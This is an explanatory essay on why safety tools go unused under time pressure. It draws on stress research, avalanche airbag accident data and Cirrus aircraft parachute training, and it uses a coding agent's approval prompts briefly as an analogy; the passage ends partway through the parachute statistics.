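# Why safety tools go unused when time is short: from avalanche airbags to AI agents

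## How a safety tool can be present and still go unused

A safety tool is anything people keep ready for a danger they hope not to meet, such as a reserve parachute or an emergency checklist in an operating room. Software has safety tools too, such as the approval prompt. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer, often stops before an action to show this prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that action. Most safety tools do nothing until a person acts, and quite often the person doesn't. Skydivers have died because they never opened the reserve after the main canopy failed.

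Uptake is the share of times people use a tool when a situation calls for it, and it can be low even where everybody owns one. A regulator can check that an AI product has a warning, a review step or a stop button. But the protection such a feature gives depends on what users do in the seconds or minutes when it matters, which is much harder to check. Mountaineering, aviation and medicine have had the same problem for longer.

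### Five steps and their arithmetic

Take a fire extinguisher and a burning pan. Five things have to go right:

1. The tool is present. The household owns an extinguisher, and it is in the kitchen and not the garage.
2. The tool is ready. The cylinder still holds pressure. Other tools need a charged battery, or someone has to arm them or switch them on.
3. The user notices the danger and grasps what it is.
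4. The user chooses the tool, and does not throw water or run.
5. The user operates it in time, pulling the pin and squeezing the handle before the curtains catch.

Pulling the pin and squeezing the handle is this tool's activation, the step that makes it work. Activation can also be automatic. A sprinkler works without anyone having to notice, choose or operate anything, so three of the five steps are unnecessary.

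People can fail at a late step in using a safety tool as well as an early one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, mentions people who put on gas masks but suffocated because they had not opened the filters. People can also use a tool too soon. *Why so many people perish needlessly in emergencies* (Jarrett, 2008) gives the example of air-crash passengers who endanger themselves by inflating their life-jackets too early.

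The chance that the tool works on a given occasion is the product of the chances at each step:

P(use) = P(present) × P(ready) × P(notices) × P(chooses) × P(operates in time)

Each chance in the product is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. If every step succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), so nearly one occasion in four goes wrong although no single step looks bad. The product also shows which improvements would help most. If four steps have a 95% chance of success and choosing the tool has a 40% chance, the overall chance is about 33%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that only to 40%, while raising the weak step to 95% would raise it to 77%.

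Multiplying the chances of each step works even when the steps aren't independent, provided each chance is measured given that the earlier steps have happened. These conditional chances are easy to get wrong. For example, a trainer might test how often calm students can pull a handle, but the calculation should use how often a frightened person who has just understood what is happening can do it.

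Nuclear safety analysts use a similar calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely a reactor crew is to miss an action that a safety analysis counts on. Its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) splits the action into detecting a cue, understanding it, deciding, executing the decision and, where several teams take part, coordinating between them. NRC staff estimate the chance of each kind of failure assuming the earlier steps succeeded, then multiply the chances of success. The calculation here also needs separate steps for whether the tool is present and ready, because people leave safety tools at home, which they cannot do with a reactor's controls.

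### Time available and time required

The NRC analysts add a separate term for the clock. They write the overall chance of failure as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

where Pc is the chance that the person gets the task wrong even with enough time, and Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. Both times vary, and the variation matters. Suppose an action takes 8 seconds on average and the danger leaves 10. A comparison of averages shows two seconds to spare. If each time varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds (on a bell curve, and independently), the person still runs out of time on about 24% of occasions. If the same person would also bungle the task one time in ten at leisure, overall failure comes to 1 − 0.9 × 0.76, or about 32%.

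Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time to decide or act than the task would normally take. The NRC analysts use the term only for the feeling, which may not match the real situation, and list it among the factors that raise Pc. A nurse who believes there is no time to fetch a checklist will go without it, even if that belief is wrong.

The time available differs between cases. A skier caught by an avalanche has seconds and only one attempt. An operating team whose patient's heart has stopped has minutes, enough to find and read a card if somebody thinks of it. A developer supervising a coding agent usually has no deadline for any particular approval prompt, but the time needed adds up over the working day. Reading a hundred prompts that each deserve thirty seconds takes fifty minutes, and each prompt interrupts other work. Fear plays little part in the developer's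 work, so what follows about acute stress applies far more to the skier and the surgeon.

### What acute stress does to attention, memory and action

*Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015) reviews several decades of this research as it applies to airline pilots, and distinguishes stress from challenge. A hard situation is a challenge when a person feels able to handle it, and it may even improve performance. Stress begins when the person faces a threat and doubts being able to manage it. The resulting anxiety reduces attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information.

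The best-known effect of stress is that it narrows attention. The review describes a 1971 experiment in which novice divers went through a simulated dive in a pressure chamber. Their heart rates rose and they missed more of the lights at the edge of their view, but they did no worse at the task in front of them. In other experiments, noise and time pressure sometimes helped people ignore a distracting word, while other stressors made distraction worse. Dismukes and colleagues therefore make a weaker claim, that people under stress are generally worse at distributing attention as the task requires. Either effect could lead people to overlook a tool at the edge of the scene, such as a laminated card in a drawer.

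Working memory also suffers when people are about to face real danger. Leach (2011), in *Survival psychology*, describes giving novice and experienced parachutists a memory test shortly before a jump, on landing, and on a day without jumping. Both groups did equally worse before the jump, but the experienced parachutists recovered more fully on landing. Leach suggests that the routine for opening the reserve is stored in long-term memory, that nothing in the air triggers it, and that an overloaded mind fails to retrieve it. This explanation is conjecture, because no one was tested under a failed canopy. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) reports that a meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues also found that acute stress impaired working memory and mental flexibility, though Dang disputes its findings on self-restraint.

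Stress also impairs recall, but with a delay. Klier and Buratto (2020), in *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, reviewed 25 experiments in which people learned something, went through a stressor such as a mock job interview or a hand in ice-cold water, and then took a memory test. Stress impaired memory in 16 experiments and improved it in two. Almost all the impairment appeared when the test came ten minutes or more after the stress began. In the five experiments that tested memory immediately, stressed and unstressed groups mostly scored alike. The delay is probably due to cortisol, a hormone the body releases over several minutes. Impaired recall is therefore a better explanation for a surgeon who cannot remember a drug dose fifteen minutes into a crisis than for a skier who does not pull a handle within five seconds. The findings plausibly extend to rarely used emergency procedures,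 but most of the experiments used word lists and pictures.

In an experiment that Dismukes and colleagues cite, a dose of cortisone reduced people's recall of word pairs but left their ability to recognise them intact. This favours written aids, because somebody reading from a card has to recognise the right step, which is easier than recalling it.

Ambulance crews have a saying that people under pressure fall to the level of their training. Nine of the 25 US ambulance clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) expressed this view. The paper also cites an experiment that supports the idea that practice protects an action. In a simulated cardiac emergency, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their communication, overall performance and later recall of the case all declined.

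Laboratory support has weakened for the idea that stress makes old habits override what a person is trying to do. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) put about half of 129 participants through a stressful procedure and then had everyone practise particular key presses over 784 trials. When the task later called for the other key, the stressed participants mistakenly gave the trained response no more often than the rest. Two replications of earlier work, in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors* (2023), also did not reproduce the shift towards habit, but they are weaker evidence because even the unstressed participants failed to adjust when the rewards changed. People can probably still carry out a practised safety drill when they are afraid, but it is much less clear whether fear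 by itself makes them revert to the wrong habit.

The evidence for freezing comes mostly from accident accounts. When an engine fire filled a Boeing 737 with smoke at Manchester airport in 1985, killing 55 people, some passengers stayed in their seats until the fumes reached them. Leach (2005), in *Cognitive paralysis in an emergency*, starts from witness reports like these and proposes that the brain's system for supervising non-routine action stalls when events move too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation has drawn on pilot interviews, accident reports and a simulator experiment to suggest that freezing may be more common among airline pilots than the industry realises. Witnesses can see that somebody did not move, but not whether the person was paralysed, had not understood, or was waiting for an instruction.

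Accident records give some idea of where trained people go wrong. Dismukes and colleagues identified 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents. Of these, 50 were poor comprehension or assessment of the situation, 36 were unintended omissions of a required action, and only 10 were poor physical execution. These counts suggest that crews have more trouble noticing and understanding a situation than working the controls. But the researchers could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure or unfamiliarity, and they had no uneventful flights for comparison.

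### Disuse, misuse and habituation

People also neglect safety tools for months when there is no emergency. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley gave two of the patterns their usual names.

Disuse means neglecting an aid that would have helped. For example, a driver switches off the lane-departure warning because it beeps on every narrow road, then falls asleep at the wheel one night while it is still off. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Slowness alone can lead to disuse, and Hou and colleagues note that people making emergency medical decisions often disregard tools they find cumbersome or time-consuming.

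Misuse is relying on an aid when it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a flooded road. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Getting more people to use a tool does not prevent misuse. A developer who lets an agent proceed because an automated check found nothing has used the check, but may still lose a database.

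Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that repeats without consequence, as when neighbours stop looking up at a car alarm that keeps going off. People don't decide to ignore the alarm, and they may notice it less and less while still believing in it. Of the five steps, habituation impairs noticing, while disuse impairs readiness or choice. False alarms (warnings given when the danger is absent) contribute to both, and when the danger is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

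### Why uptake is hard to measure

Leach reports that skydivers who never opened the reserve made up 11% of parachuting deaths. This figure is a share of deaths, so it doesn't show how often skydivers who needed the reserve failed to open it. Suppose the files hold 100 deaths, 11 of them skydivers who never opened the reserve. If those 11 came out of 110 jumps that called for the reserve, skydivers opened it 90% of the time. If they came out of 11,000, skydivers opened it 99.9% of the time. Either way, the share of deaths is 11%. Accident files omit most of the successes because a skydiver who opens the reserve and lands safely gives investigators no accident to record.

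Measuring use as a share of owners creates a different error, because it includes people who never needed the tool. Suppose 1,000 skiers own an avalanche airbag, five are caught in avalanches one winter while wearing one, and four of those five inflate it. Only 0.4% of owners used the airbag that winter, but 80% of those who needed it did. Use should be measured against the occasions when the tool was needed, and someone has to decide which occasions count. After an accident that looks easy, partly because of hindsight. For an AI agent's approval prompts it can take a lot of work, since perhaps a handful in several thousand concern an action the user should refuse, and finding them means examining what each command would have done.

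Simulations can supply the missing denominator, which is the total number of crews who faced the emergency. Researchers can put every crew into the same staged emergency and count how many try to use the tool. But the participants know they are in an exercise and usually expect something to go wrong.

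## Avalanche airbags that are carried but not inflated

An avalanche airbag is a backpack or vest with one or two folded balloons inside. When the wearer pulls a handle on the shoulder strap, compressed gas or a battery-powered fan fills the balloons. *Do avalanche airbags lead to riskier choices among backcountry and out-of-bounds skiers?* (Haegeli, Rupf and Karlen, 2019) gives their total volume as about 150 litres. In moving snow, small lumps slip down into the gaps and larger objects rise, like Brazil nuts in a shaken bag of mixed nuts, so a skier with inflated balloons tends to finish nearer the surface.

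Most people who die in avalanches suffocate. According to the medical review *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients*, 96% of people whose head and chest stayed clear of the snow were alive when rescuers got them out, compared with 48% of those whose head and chest were buried. Survival among those buried this way drops sharply after about ten minutes. Skiers' other standard equipment is a transceiver (a radio beacon that companions can home in on), a probe and a shovel, which can only shorten a burial, whereas an airbag can prevent one.

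An avalanche airbag can go unused because the pack is not ready or because the wearer does not pull the handle in time. Before setting out, the wearer has to charge the battery or fit a full cylinder, fasten the leg strap and take the handle out of its pocket. When the snow breaks, the wearer has to realise what is happening, think of the airbag, find the handle (perhaps with a ski pole in each hand) and pull hard. The Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Accident Report* on a death at Powderhouse Peak describes a trigger still zipped inside the shoulder strap. *Measuring Success Rates, Reaction Times and Education Opportunities for Deploying Avalanche Airbags* (Benel, 2023) cites a 2019 Colorado accident in which the handle was out and the system worked, but the bag had not inflated.

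### How often the bags stay shut

*The effectiveness of avalanche airbags* (Haegeli, Falk and colleagues, 2014) provides the best count of airbags that were worn but did not inflate. It covers 245 accidents involving 424 people, from 1994 to 2012, in Austria, Canada, France, Norway, Slovakia, Switzerland and the United States. In each accident, at least one person wore an airbag and the avalanche could have buried somebody. Of the 307 people who wore airbags, 61 (20%) had one that did not inflate.

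The researchers estimated how much an inflated airbag helps using only the 66 accidents that caught both people with airbags and people without, to guard against biased reporting. Kurzeder (2014) explains in *How effective are avalanche airbags?* that many harmless avalanches go unreported, while manufacturers seek out and publicise accidents involving their products. An earlier study with only 35 airbag wearers had found that 97% survived, and the manufacturer ABS used that figure in its advertising.

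The newer estimate is more modest. After adjustment for avalanche size and injuries, the risk of critical burial (one that impairs breathing) was 47% without an inflated bag and 20% with one. About 44% of critically buried people died, against 3% of the rest. Overall mortality follows from these figures:

without an inflated bag: 0.47 × 0.44 + 0.53 × 0.03 ≈ 22%

with an inflated bag: 0.20 × 0.44 + 0.80 × 0.03 ≈ 11%

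Mortality is 11 percentage points lower with an inflated airbag than without an airbag, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 18. If one wearer in five has a bag that doesn't inflate and faces the same 22% risk as someone without one, average mortality among wearers is 0.80 × 11 + 0.20 × 22, or about 13%. This reduces the benefit from 11 points to 9. A bag that always inflated would halve the risk of death, while the bags as people actually used them cut it by about 40%.

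The researchers knew why the bag failed in 52 of the 61 cases. In 60% of these, the wearer had not triggered it. Poor maintenance, such as a wrongly inserted cylinder, accounted for 12% and device faults for 17%. In the remaining 12%, the avalanche destroyed the bag. If the same proportions hold for all 61 cases, about 12% of all wearers failed to trigger their airbags. If they had all succeeded, the benefit would have been about 10 percentage points instead of 9, or roughly one more life saved for every hundred wearers caught. That gain is worthwhile but small compared with the uncertainty about the benefit itself.

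Darms and Zweifel's (2015) slides, *The effectiveness of avalanche airbags*, give non-inflation rates of 5% for professionals and 14% for everyone else. Both rates are below the overall rate of 20%, so they presumably count only failures by the wearer. The 20% may be too low, because it comes from the full set of accidents, which could over-represent publicised successes.

Newer figures are scarce, and Benel was still relying on the 2014 study nine years later. SnoWest's *Avalanche Awareness 101* (2019) reports that 64% of the American snowmobilers killed in the winter of 2017–18 had airbags, and that 43% of that group had not deployed them. The percentages fit 11 deaths, with seven people carrying airbags and three of those seven not deploying them. The 43% is a share of deaths, like the skydiving figure in the previous section, so it can't be compared directly with the 20% for everyone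 caught. People whose bags stay shut are twice as likely to die, so if 20% of bags stayed shut among everyone caught, 33% would be shut among the dead. Three out of seven is close to that, and seven people are too few to show whether the rate has improved or worsened since 2012.

### A field test with a shouted warning

Accident files can show that someone didn't pull the airbag handle, but they seldom show why. Benel, a ski patroller at Snowmass in Colorado, tried to isolate the physical part of deploying an airbag.

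Nineteen members of the patrol skied a run with an average slope of 36 degrees in the winter of 2021/22, wearing the electric airbag pack they use every day. They were told to treat the run as backcountry terrain that might avalanche. A facilitator stood halfway down with a high-speed camera and chose at random whether to shout "avalanche!" as each skier came past. Seventeen of the 19 inflated their bags, on average 3.4 seconds after the shout. Two stumbled while trying, and nobody fell.

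This result is best read as an upper bound on what to expect from ordinary skiers. A shout alerted the patrollers, who were already thinking about avalanches because of the briefing. They also knew the pack well, and no snow was sliding towards them. A recreational skier may have to recognise from a crack in the snow that the slope is moving, then find a handle they haven't touched since unpacking the airbag. With only 19 people, the 89% success rate is also imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 99%), so it doesn't conflict with the 5% failure rate among professionals in real accidents.

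The times varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 seconds. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about one patroller in five would need more than five seconds. Those patrollers would be too slow if an avalanche left them only five seconds, even after a clear warning.

### Two accidents in February 2026

On 17 February 2026 an avalanche near Castle Peak, northwest of Lake Tahoe in California, caught 13 of the 15 skiers in a guided party and killed nine. SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* (2026) quotes the Sierra Avalanche Center's findings that several members of the party wore airbag packs and none deployed one. According to the coroner, cited in CBS News' *Guide company's report on California avalanche that killed 9 near Lake Tahoe* (2026), all nine victims suffocated, which is the kind of death airbags are meant to prevent.

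The details suggest that the skiers should not be blamed for failing to pull the handles. A guide shouted "Avalanche", much as in Benel's test, but one client who looked up saw a wall of white carrying other people's skis and clothing, and had time only to dive behind a dead tree. Snow had been falling at four inches an hour. Dale Atkins, who has spent five decades in mountain rescue and avalanche work, suspects that the guides did not realise they were in an avalanche path, according to WTOP News' *Analysis by avalanche experts questions decisions by guides* (2026). An avalanche professional commissioned by the guide company came to a similar view. According to Gegan's *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche* (2026), the same inquiry also found that no survivor reported the "whumpf" of collapsing snow that can precede a slide.

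Atkins also told the ABC7 reporter J. R. Stone that the airbags would probably not have worked so low on the slope, even if the group had been prepared. This is likely because the sorting effect needs moving snow, and snow near the bottom is about to stop and pile up. Eight of the dead lay three to eight feet deep in an area 20 feet square. Nobody can test Atkins's judgement now, but if it is right, the Castle Peak avalanche is weak evidence of how many people die because their airbags were not inflated. It still shows how little time a wearer may have.

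The equipment that people had more time to use did work. A guide and a client who had dropped back to fix a binding escaped the slide. The guide used a transceiver to find two buried people, and digging them out saved their lives.

California's workplace safety agency later cited the company for several violations, including failing to assess the need for protective equipment such as airbags and failing to provide it. The company is appealing, according to CBS News' *Cal/OSHA investigation on deadly Tahoe-area avalanche finds multiple safety violations* (2026). With more airbags, more skiers would have carried one, but the skiers who already had one did not use it.

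Five days after Castle Peak, an avalanche killed a man riding a snowbike, a motorcycle fitted with a ski and a track, in Caribou Basin, Utah. The Utah Avalanche Center's *Accident* report (2026) describes a group of seven, most of them very experienced, all carrying a transceiver, probe, shovel and airbag. They knew about the weak layer in the snow and had agreed to stay off steep ground. Late in the day they spread out for one last session, and when they regrouped one rider was missing. His friends came across a fresh avalanche and searched the debris but picked up no signal. A dog found him the next morning, about two feet down. His airbag was armed but he had not deployed it, and his transceiver was switched off.

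The two devices failed at different steps. The transceiver was off, and the group had plenty of time to notice. At the trailhead the riders asked each other whether they had their transceivers, but they did not check that each one was transmitting, although a device for testing this stood beside them. The airbag was ready to use but was not inflated in the few seconds after the slope broke. Nobody was watching, so it is impossible to say whether he reached for the handle.

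### Practice, handle position and other triggers

Benel's informal surveys suggest that most airbag owners have never fired the bag while skiing a slope steep enough to avalanche. One reason is that a gas pack needs a refill after every use, while an electric pack needs only a charged battery. Pascal Haegeli, who led the 2014 study, told the outdoor-equipment site GearJunkie that he strongly favours electric systems because they let people practise more.

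The patrollers learned something from even one attempt. One said the most valuable lesson was how much force the handle needed, and warned that a skier might not hear the bag inflate. The gap between professionals and other skiers is also consistent with practice helping, but professionals probably also recognise avalanches sooner and may be more careful about arming the handle. We lack a comparison of trained and untrained skiers in real avalanches. Aviation has evidence closer to such a comparison, from the retraining of pilots whose aircraft carry parachutes.

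Practice might also make people less reluctant to use the airbag. *Snow Fall*, a New York Times feature about a fatal avalanche, describes how the professional skier Elyse Saugstad triggered hers just before the snow knocked her down. Her first thought was that she would be embarrassed in front of the other experts for using it. A skier who has inflated the bag a dozen times for practice has less reason to wait until she is certain it's an emergency.

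The position of the handle is easier to change. Fifteen of Benel's 19 patrollers reached across the chest with the opposite hand. One patroller suggested moving the handle towards the middle of the body, and another thought some people leave it where the factory put it. Adjusting it takes a minute at home. It is unknown whether this saves any time on a slope, and the test had only two failures, too few to show which grip works best.

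Other triggers could inflate the bag without any action by the wearer. A radio link could let one skier inflate everybody's bag, or a sensor could inflate the bag when it detects the violent motion of an avalanche. The accident figures here describe bags that wearers fire themselves, so the case for either idea rests on reasoning. A radio link requires a companion who is watching, and at Caribou Basin nobody was. At Castle Peak the two who had dropped back did not see the avalanche, and the guide who shouted had no more time than anyone else. A sensor would have suited Caribou Basin better, but it would have to tell an avalanche from an ordinary fall, because skiers will not put up for long with a pack that inflates whenever they tumble. It could also help only in the 12% or so of cases in which the wearer fails to pull the trigger, since a bag with a badly fitted cylinder or a torn balloon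 will fail whatever triggers it.

### Whether airbags make skiers take more risk

An old objection to safety equipment is that people offset the added safety by taking more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. Darms and Zweifel point out that being caught in an avalanche one size larger raises the risk of death by almost as much as an airbag lowers it. Sizes on the five-point scale differ greatly (a typical size 3 avalanche has ten times the volume of a size 2), but a skier can risk a larger avalanche just by choosing a bigger slope.

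Owners could also lose the benefit of an airbag by taking more risks and getting caught more often. With 20% of bags failing to inflate, an airbag lowers the chance of dying in a given avalanche from 22% to 13%, so getting caught about 1.7 times as often would cancel the benefit. If every bag inflated, owners would have to get caught twice as often to cancel it.

Early surveys compared airbag users with non-users. In one that Haegeli, Rupf and Karlen review, users judged the danger of 19 avalanche situations much as non-users did but were more willing to ski the slopes, and 18% of users admitted having skied at least one slope they would have avoided without an airbag. That admission suggests that airbags led some users to take more risk. The difference in willingness is weaker evidence, because bold skiers may be more likely to buy airbags.

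Haegeli and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their own 2017 survey of 406 skiers, mostly from Switzerland, Germany and Austria. Each skier chose between pairs of ski runs, or staying in the resort, under various avalanche conditions. Halfway through, the survey told airbag owners that their pack was away for repair and told the others that they could borrow one. The owners' choices hardly changed. The non-owners had preferred slopes with trees and disliked narrow chutes, but these preferences disappeared with a borrowed airbag. The survey only measured choices about photographs on a screen. The effect may also fade as an airbag becomes familiar, which would explain why the owners' choices hardly changed.

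The survey also asked when people had been in avalanches. Among the 40 most thrill-seeking owners, the rate rose sevenfold, from 0.006 a year before they bought an airbag to 0.045 afterwards, but this is based on two avalanches before and six after. For all 160 owners with usable answers, the rate rose 1.8 times, from 0.016 to 0.029. Taken at face value, that is just enough to cancel the airbag's benefit. But the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and skiers may well buy an airbag when they are moving on to harder terrain anyway.

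Field evidence suggests otherwise. For *The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study* (2024), Streicher, Brugger and colleagues interviewed 157 groups in car parks in the Austrian Alps before and after their tours, and compared the routes with an expert assessment of that day's dangerous spots. Groups with more airbags neither planned nor completed riskier tours. This is better evidence about behaviour than an online survey because it covers slopes people actually skied. However, it cannot show what the same groups would have done without their airbags, so it could miss a modest effect or one limited to a few thrill-seekers.

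The groups did overrate the equipment. On average, they guessed that an airbag would save 18 of every 100 people caught, about twice the true figure. But nearly half of them also named human error, such as failing to deploy the bag, as a limitation. Haegeli, Rupf and Karlen think some skiers probably do take more risk with an airbag, but they don't consider this a strong argument against wearing one. They want avalanche courses and user manuals to warn people that they may take more risk.

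## Aircraft parachutes that pilots learned to use

Cirrus Aircraft, an American manufacturer of light aircraft, fits every aeroplane it sells with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft with the people inside. For the first decade or so, many pilots crashed without using it. Around 2012 Cirrus and its owners' association changed the training, and pilots began using the parachute about twice as often in accidents where they were high enough for it to work. Because there are records from before and after the change, the Cirrus is a better test than the avalanche airbag of whether training can get more people to use a safety tool.

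### A handle and a minimum height

The red handle that releases the parachute is in the ceiling between the two front seats. According to Cirrus Aircraft's *Guide to the Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS)* (2021), the pilot or a passenger removes a cover and pulls the handle down with both hands, as in a chin-up, using about 45 pounds of force. A rocket then pulls the parachute out from behind the baggage compartment. The Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association (COPA, 2023) reports that in tests the aircraft lost all its forward speed within eight seconds and then came down at about 20 miles an hour. The impact is like a drop from 13 feet, and Cirrus designed the seats and landing gear to absorb it.

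Pilots have to pull early because the parachute needs height to open. In tests, the original models lost 400 feet from level flight and 920 feet from a spin, and a heavier later version lost 561 and 1,081 feet. Pilots also have to pull before the plane is going too fast. Cirrus has demonstrated the parachute at up to 133 to 140 knots, depending on the model. People have survived pulls at 187 knots, but one parachute failed at about 270. A pilot who spends the first half-minute of a dive trying to recover may end up both too low and too fast for the parachute to work.

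On 25 November 2026, a Cirrus lost engine power while approaching an airport in Texas. The pilot used the parachute, and the aircraft came down among trees about half a mile from the runway. Infobae's *Una avioneta con cuatro personas cayó con paracaídas en Texas* (2026) reports that all four people aboard were unhurt.

### Why pilots left the handle alone

Cirrus co-founder Dale Klapmeier explains in Flying's *Cirrus Rethinks Approach to Transition Training* that, as far as the company could tell, these pilots had never thought of using the parachute.

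Their training makes that plausible. Many had learned in aircraft without parachutes, where a pilot whose only engine stops has to set the best gliding speed and look for a field to land in. *Aw, Chute!* (Tcherniavsky, 2010) points out that the Cirrus handbook also told pilots to prepare for a forced landing if the engine would not restart. The handbook warned that the parachute would most likely destroy the aircraft and might injure or kill the people inside. Pilots who treated the parachute as a last resort were more or less following the handbook.

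Knowing about the parachute did not ensure that a pilot would use it. Before a flight in Washington State in March 2010, a pilot showed his passenger how to pull the handle. When the engine lost power, he radioed that he did not think he would reach the airport, but he never tried the parachute. The aircraft hit trees two and a half miles short of the runway, killing him and seriously injuring his passenger.

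Pride also discouraged pilots from using the parachute. The Cirrus guide lists "Real pilots don't need a parachute" among the attitudes it wants pilots to drop, along with the urge to save the aeroplane. Some critics dismissed the device as a marketing gimmick, according to *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Others thought landing in a field was safer. Cirrus replies that an aircraft touches down in a field at 60 knots or more but descends under the parachute at 17 knots, so it has about twelve times as much energy to lose in the field landing (60/17, squared). That comparison somewhat overstates the parachute's advantage, because an aircraft sliding across a smooth field loses its energy over a much longer distance. The argument is much stronger for a rough field or one with trees.

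Military pilots had been just as reluctant to use the first ejection seats in jets. They did not trust the seats, and many died without ejecting.

Some Cirrus accidents involved no landing decision. In 2006 a Cirrus carrying a couple and their three children picked up ice over Arizona, stalled and spun for 45 seconds before hitting the ground. The parachute is the only approved way to recover a Cirrus from a spin, but the pilot didn't use it. He may have forgotten it or been absorbed in working the controls.

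Rick Beach, COPA's safety specialist, reviewed the accident reports to see how many of these deaths pilots could have avoided. The flying blog Golf Hotel Whiskey quotes an early count of 55 fatal accidents in which no one deployed the parachute. Beach thought it would have had a good or high chance of working in 30 of them.

### A new way of training

The worst year was 2011, with 16 fatal Cirrus accidents worldwide, five of them within two weeks in November. According to Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus at 25*, the accidents convinced the company to act on what Beach had been urging. By 2013 Cirrus had a new course that presented the parachute as a first response to an emergency.

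Beach says in AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* that instructors now teach pilots to keep the parachute in mind throughout an emergency, and to think "not yet" rather than "no" about using it. One instructor took the controls after an engine failure and set up an ordinary forced landing, then didn't like how the approach looked and pulled the parachute handle.

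The training also made the parachute part of the routine of each flight. Before take-off, the pilot says at what heights it will be usable. During the climb, the pilot calls out "flaps and CAPS" while retracting the flaps, usually at about the height where the parachute starts to work. Pilots therefore say the parachute's name at the right moment on hundreds of flights when nothing goes wrong.

In the simulator, pilots pull the parachute handle, whereas before they might only have said they would. The editor-in-chief of Flying magazine pulled it about six times in one morning, once after running out of de-icing fluid in severe icing. Most owners of avalanche airbags haven't had similar practice.

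Cirrus and COPA also tried to make pulling the handle respectable. Beach's slogan was "pull early, pull often". Both organizations applauded pilots who used the parachute, even when other pilots might have asked why they hadn't landed instead. Many insurers waived the deductible (the part of the loss the owner pays) after a deployment.

### Deciding before take-off

The take-off briefing includes a rule for engine failure during the climb. Below 500 feet (600 in the heavier version), the pilot should land straight ahead. From there to 2,000 feet, the pilot should deploy the parachute at once. Above 2,000 feet, the pilot should look for the fault first and use the parachute if necessary. But a pilot with no other survivable option should deploy it at any height.

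Southeastern Oklahoma State University's *C.A.P.S Briefing* (2024) makes the rule even easier to apply. An altimeter normally shows height above sea level, so the university's flight school adds the height of the ground to the rule's altitudes in advance. When departing from one airport, pilots pull the parachute handle immediately if the altimeter reads between 1,300 and 2,700 feet.

Without a rule, the pilot has to estimate how far the aircraft will glide, judge the fields below and weigh the loss of an expensive aircraft against an uncertain risk of death. These judgments take time and use working memory, which acute stress reduces. If the engine stops at 1,000 feet and the aircraft glides down at 900 feet a minute, the pilot has about 33 seconds before passing 500 feet. With the rule, the pilot only has to read the altimeter, because they already weighed the risks on the ground, when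 they had time to think sensibly about pride and money.

The Cirrus guide sets a series of checks for a pilot gliding towards a runway from higher up, so that the pilot doesn't keep hoping to reach it until the plane crashes. At 2,000 feet, the pilot continues only if the landing is assured, and checks again at 1,000 feet. If the landing is still in doubt at 400 feet (561 in the heavier version), the pilot should pull the parachute immediately.

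Fighter pilots and skydivers also delay too long. Parachutist's *Don't Delay, Cut Away!* cites a US Air Force finding that delaying the decision to eject is the most common cause of death among fighter pilots. The article proposes a five-second rule for skydivers whose main canopy has failed.

Following a fixed rule will sometimes wreck an aircraft that a good pilot could have landed. The pilot also can't steer once the parachute is open, because the aircraft drifts with the wind. In April 2026 an engine stopped shortly after take-off from Santa Fe, New Mexico. The instructor took over, levelled the wings and pulled at about 500 feet, and the aircraft came down in a residential area near several homes. Both people aboard were unhurt, according to COPA's *CAPS Event #177* (2026), the latest entry in a running list of deployments. An unnecessary pull usually wrecks the aircraft and may injure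 someone, but a late pull often kills everyone aboard, so it makes sense for the rule to lean towards pulling.

The pilot still has to remember the rule. In June 2025 a pilot over Tennessee reported that her engine had lost oil pressure, and air traffic controllers suggested airports. A flight instructor in another aircraft overheard and reminded her that her Cirrus had a parachute. She pulled the handle and landed in trees, uninjured. Another instructor, quoted by Golf Hotel Whiskey, has seen many experienced Cirrus pilots pull too late in simulated engine failures at low altitude. He expects established pilots to resist a departure briefing because they feel they already know what to do.

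### How often pilots pulled before and after

Kirby (2020), in *Social Acceptance of Increased Usage of the Ballistic Parachute System*, counted deployments before and after the change. The data cover 290 Cirrus accidents in the United States from January 2001 to August 2018. Kirby used the investigators' narratives to identify the aircraft that had been at least 500 feet above the ground, and found 103. That number is close to the right denominator for measuring how often pilots used the parachute when it could have helped, because it excludes landing accidents and other cases in which it could not have.

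Through 2012, pilots used the parachute in 25 of 68 such accidents (36.8%). From 2013, they used it in 27 of 35 (77.1%). The samples are small, but the 95% intervals (about 26% to 49% and 61% to 88%) do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

Kirby writes that pilots became "5 times more likely" to use the parachute, which cannot be true of the shares, since five times 36.8% is 184%. The figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of uses divided by the number of non-uses:

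before 2013: 25 ÷ 43 ≈ 0.58

from 2013: 27 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.4

The odds of a pilot using the parachute rose by a factor of 5.8, or 5.0 after Kirby's statistical model adjusts for the cause of the accident and who was aboard. The share of pilots who used it rose by a factor of 2.1, which is the more natural meaning of "more likely".

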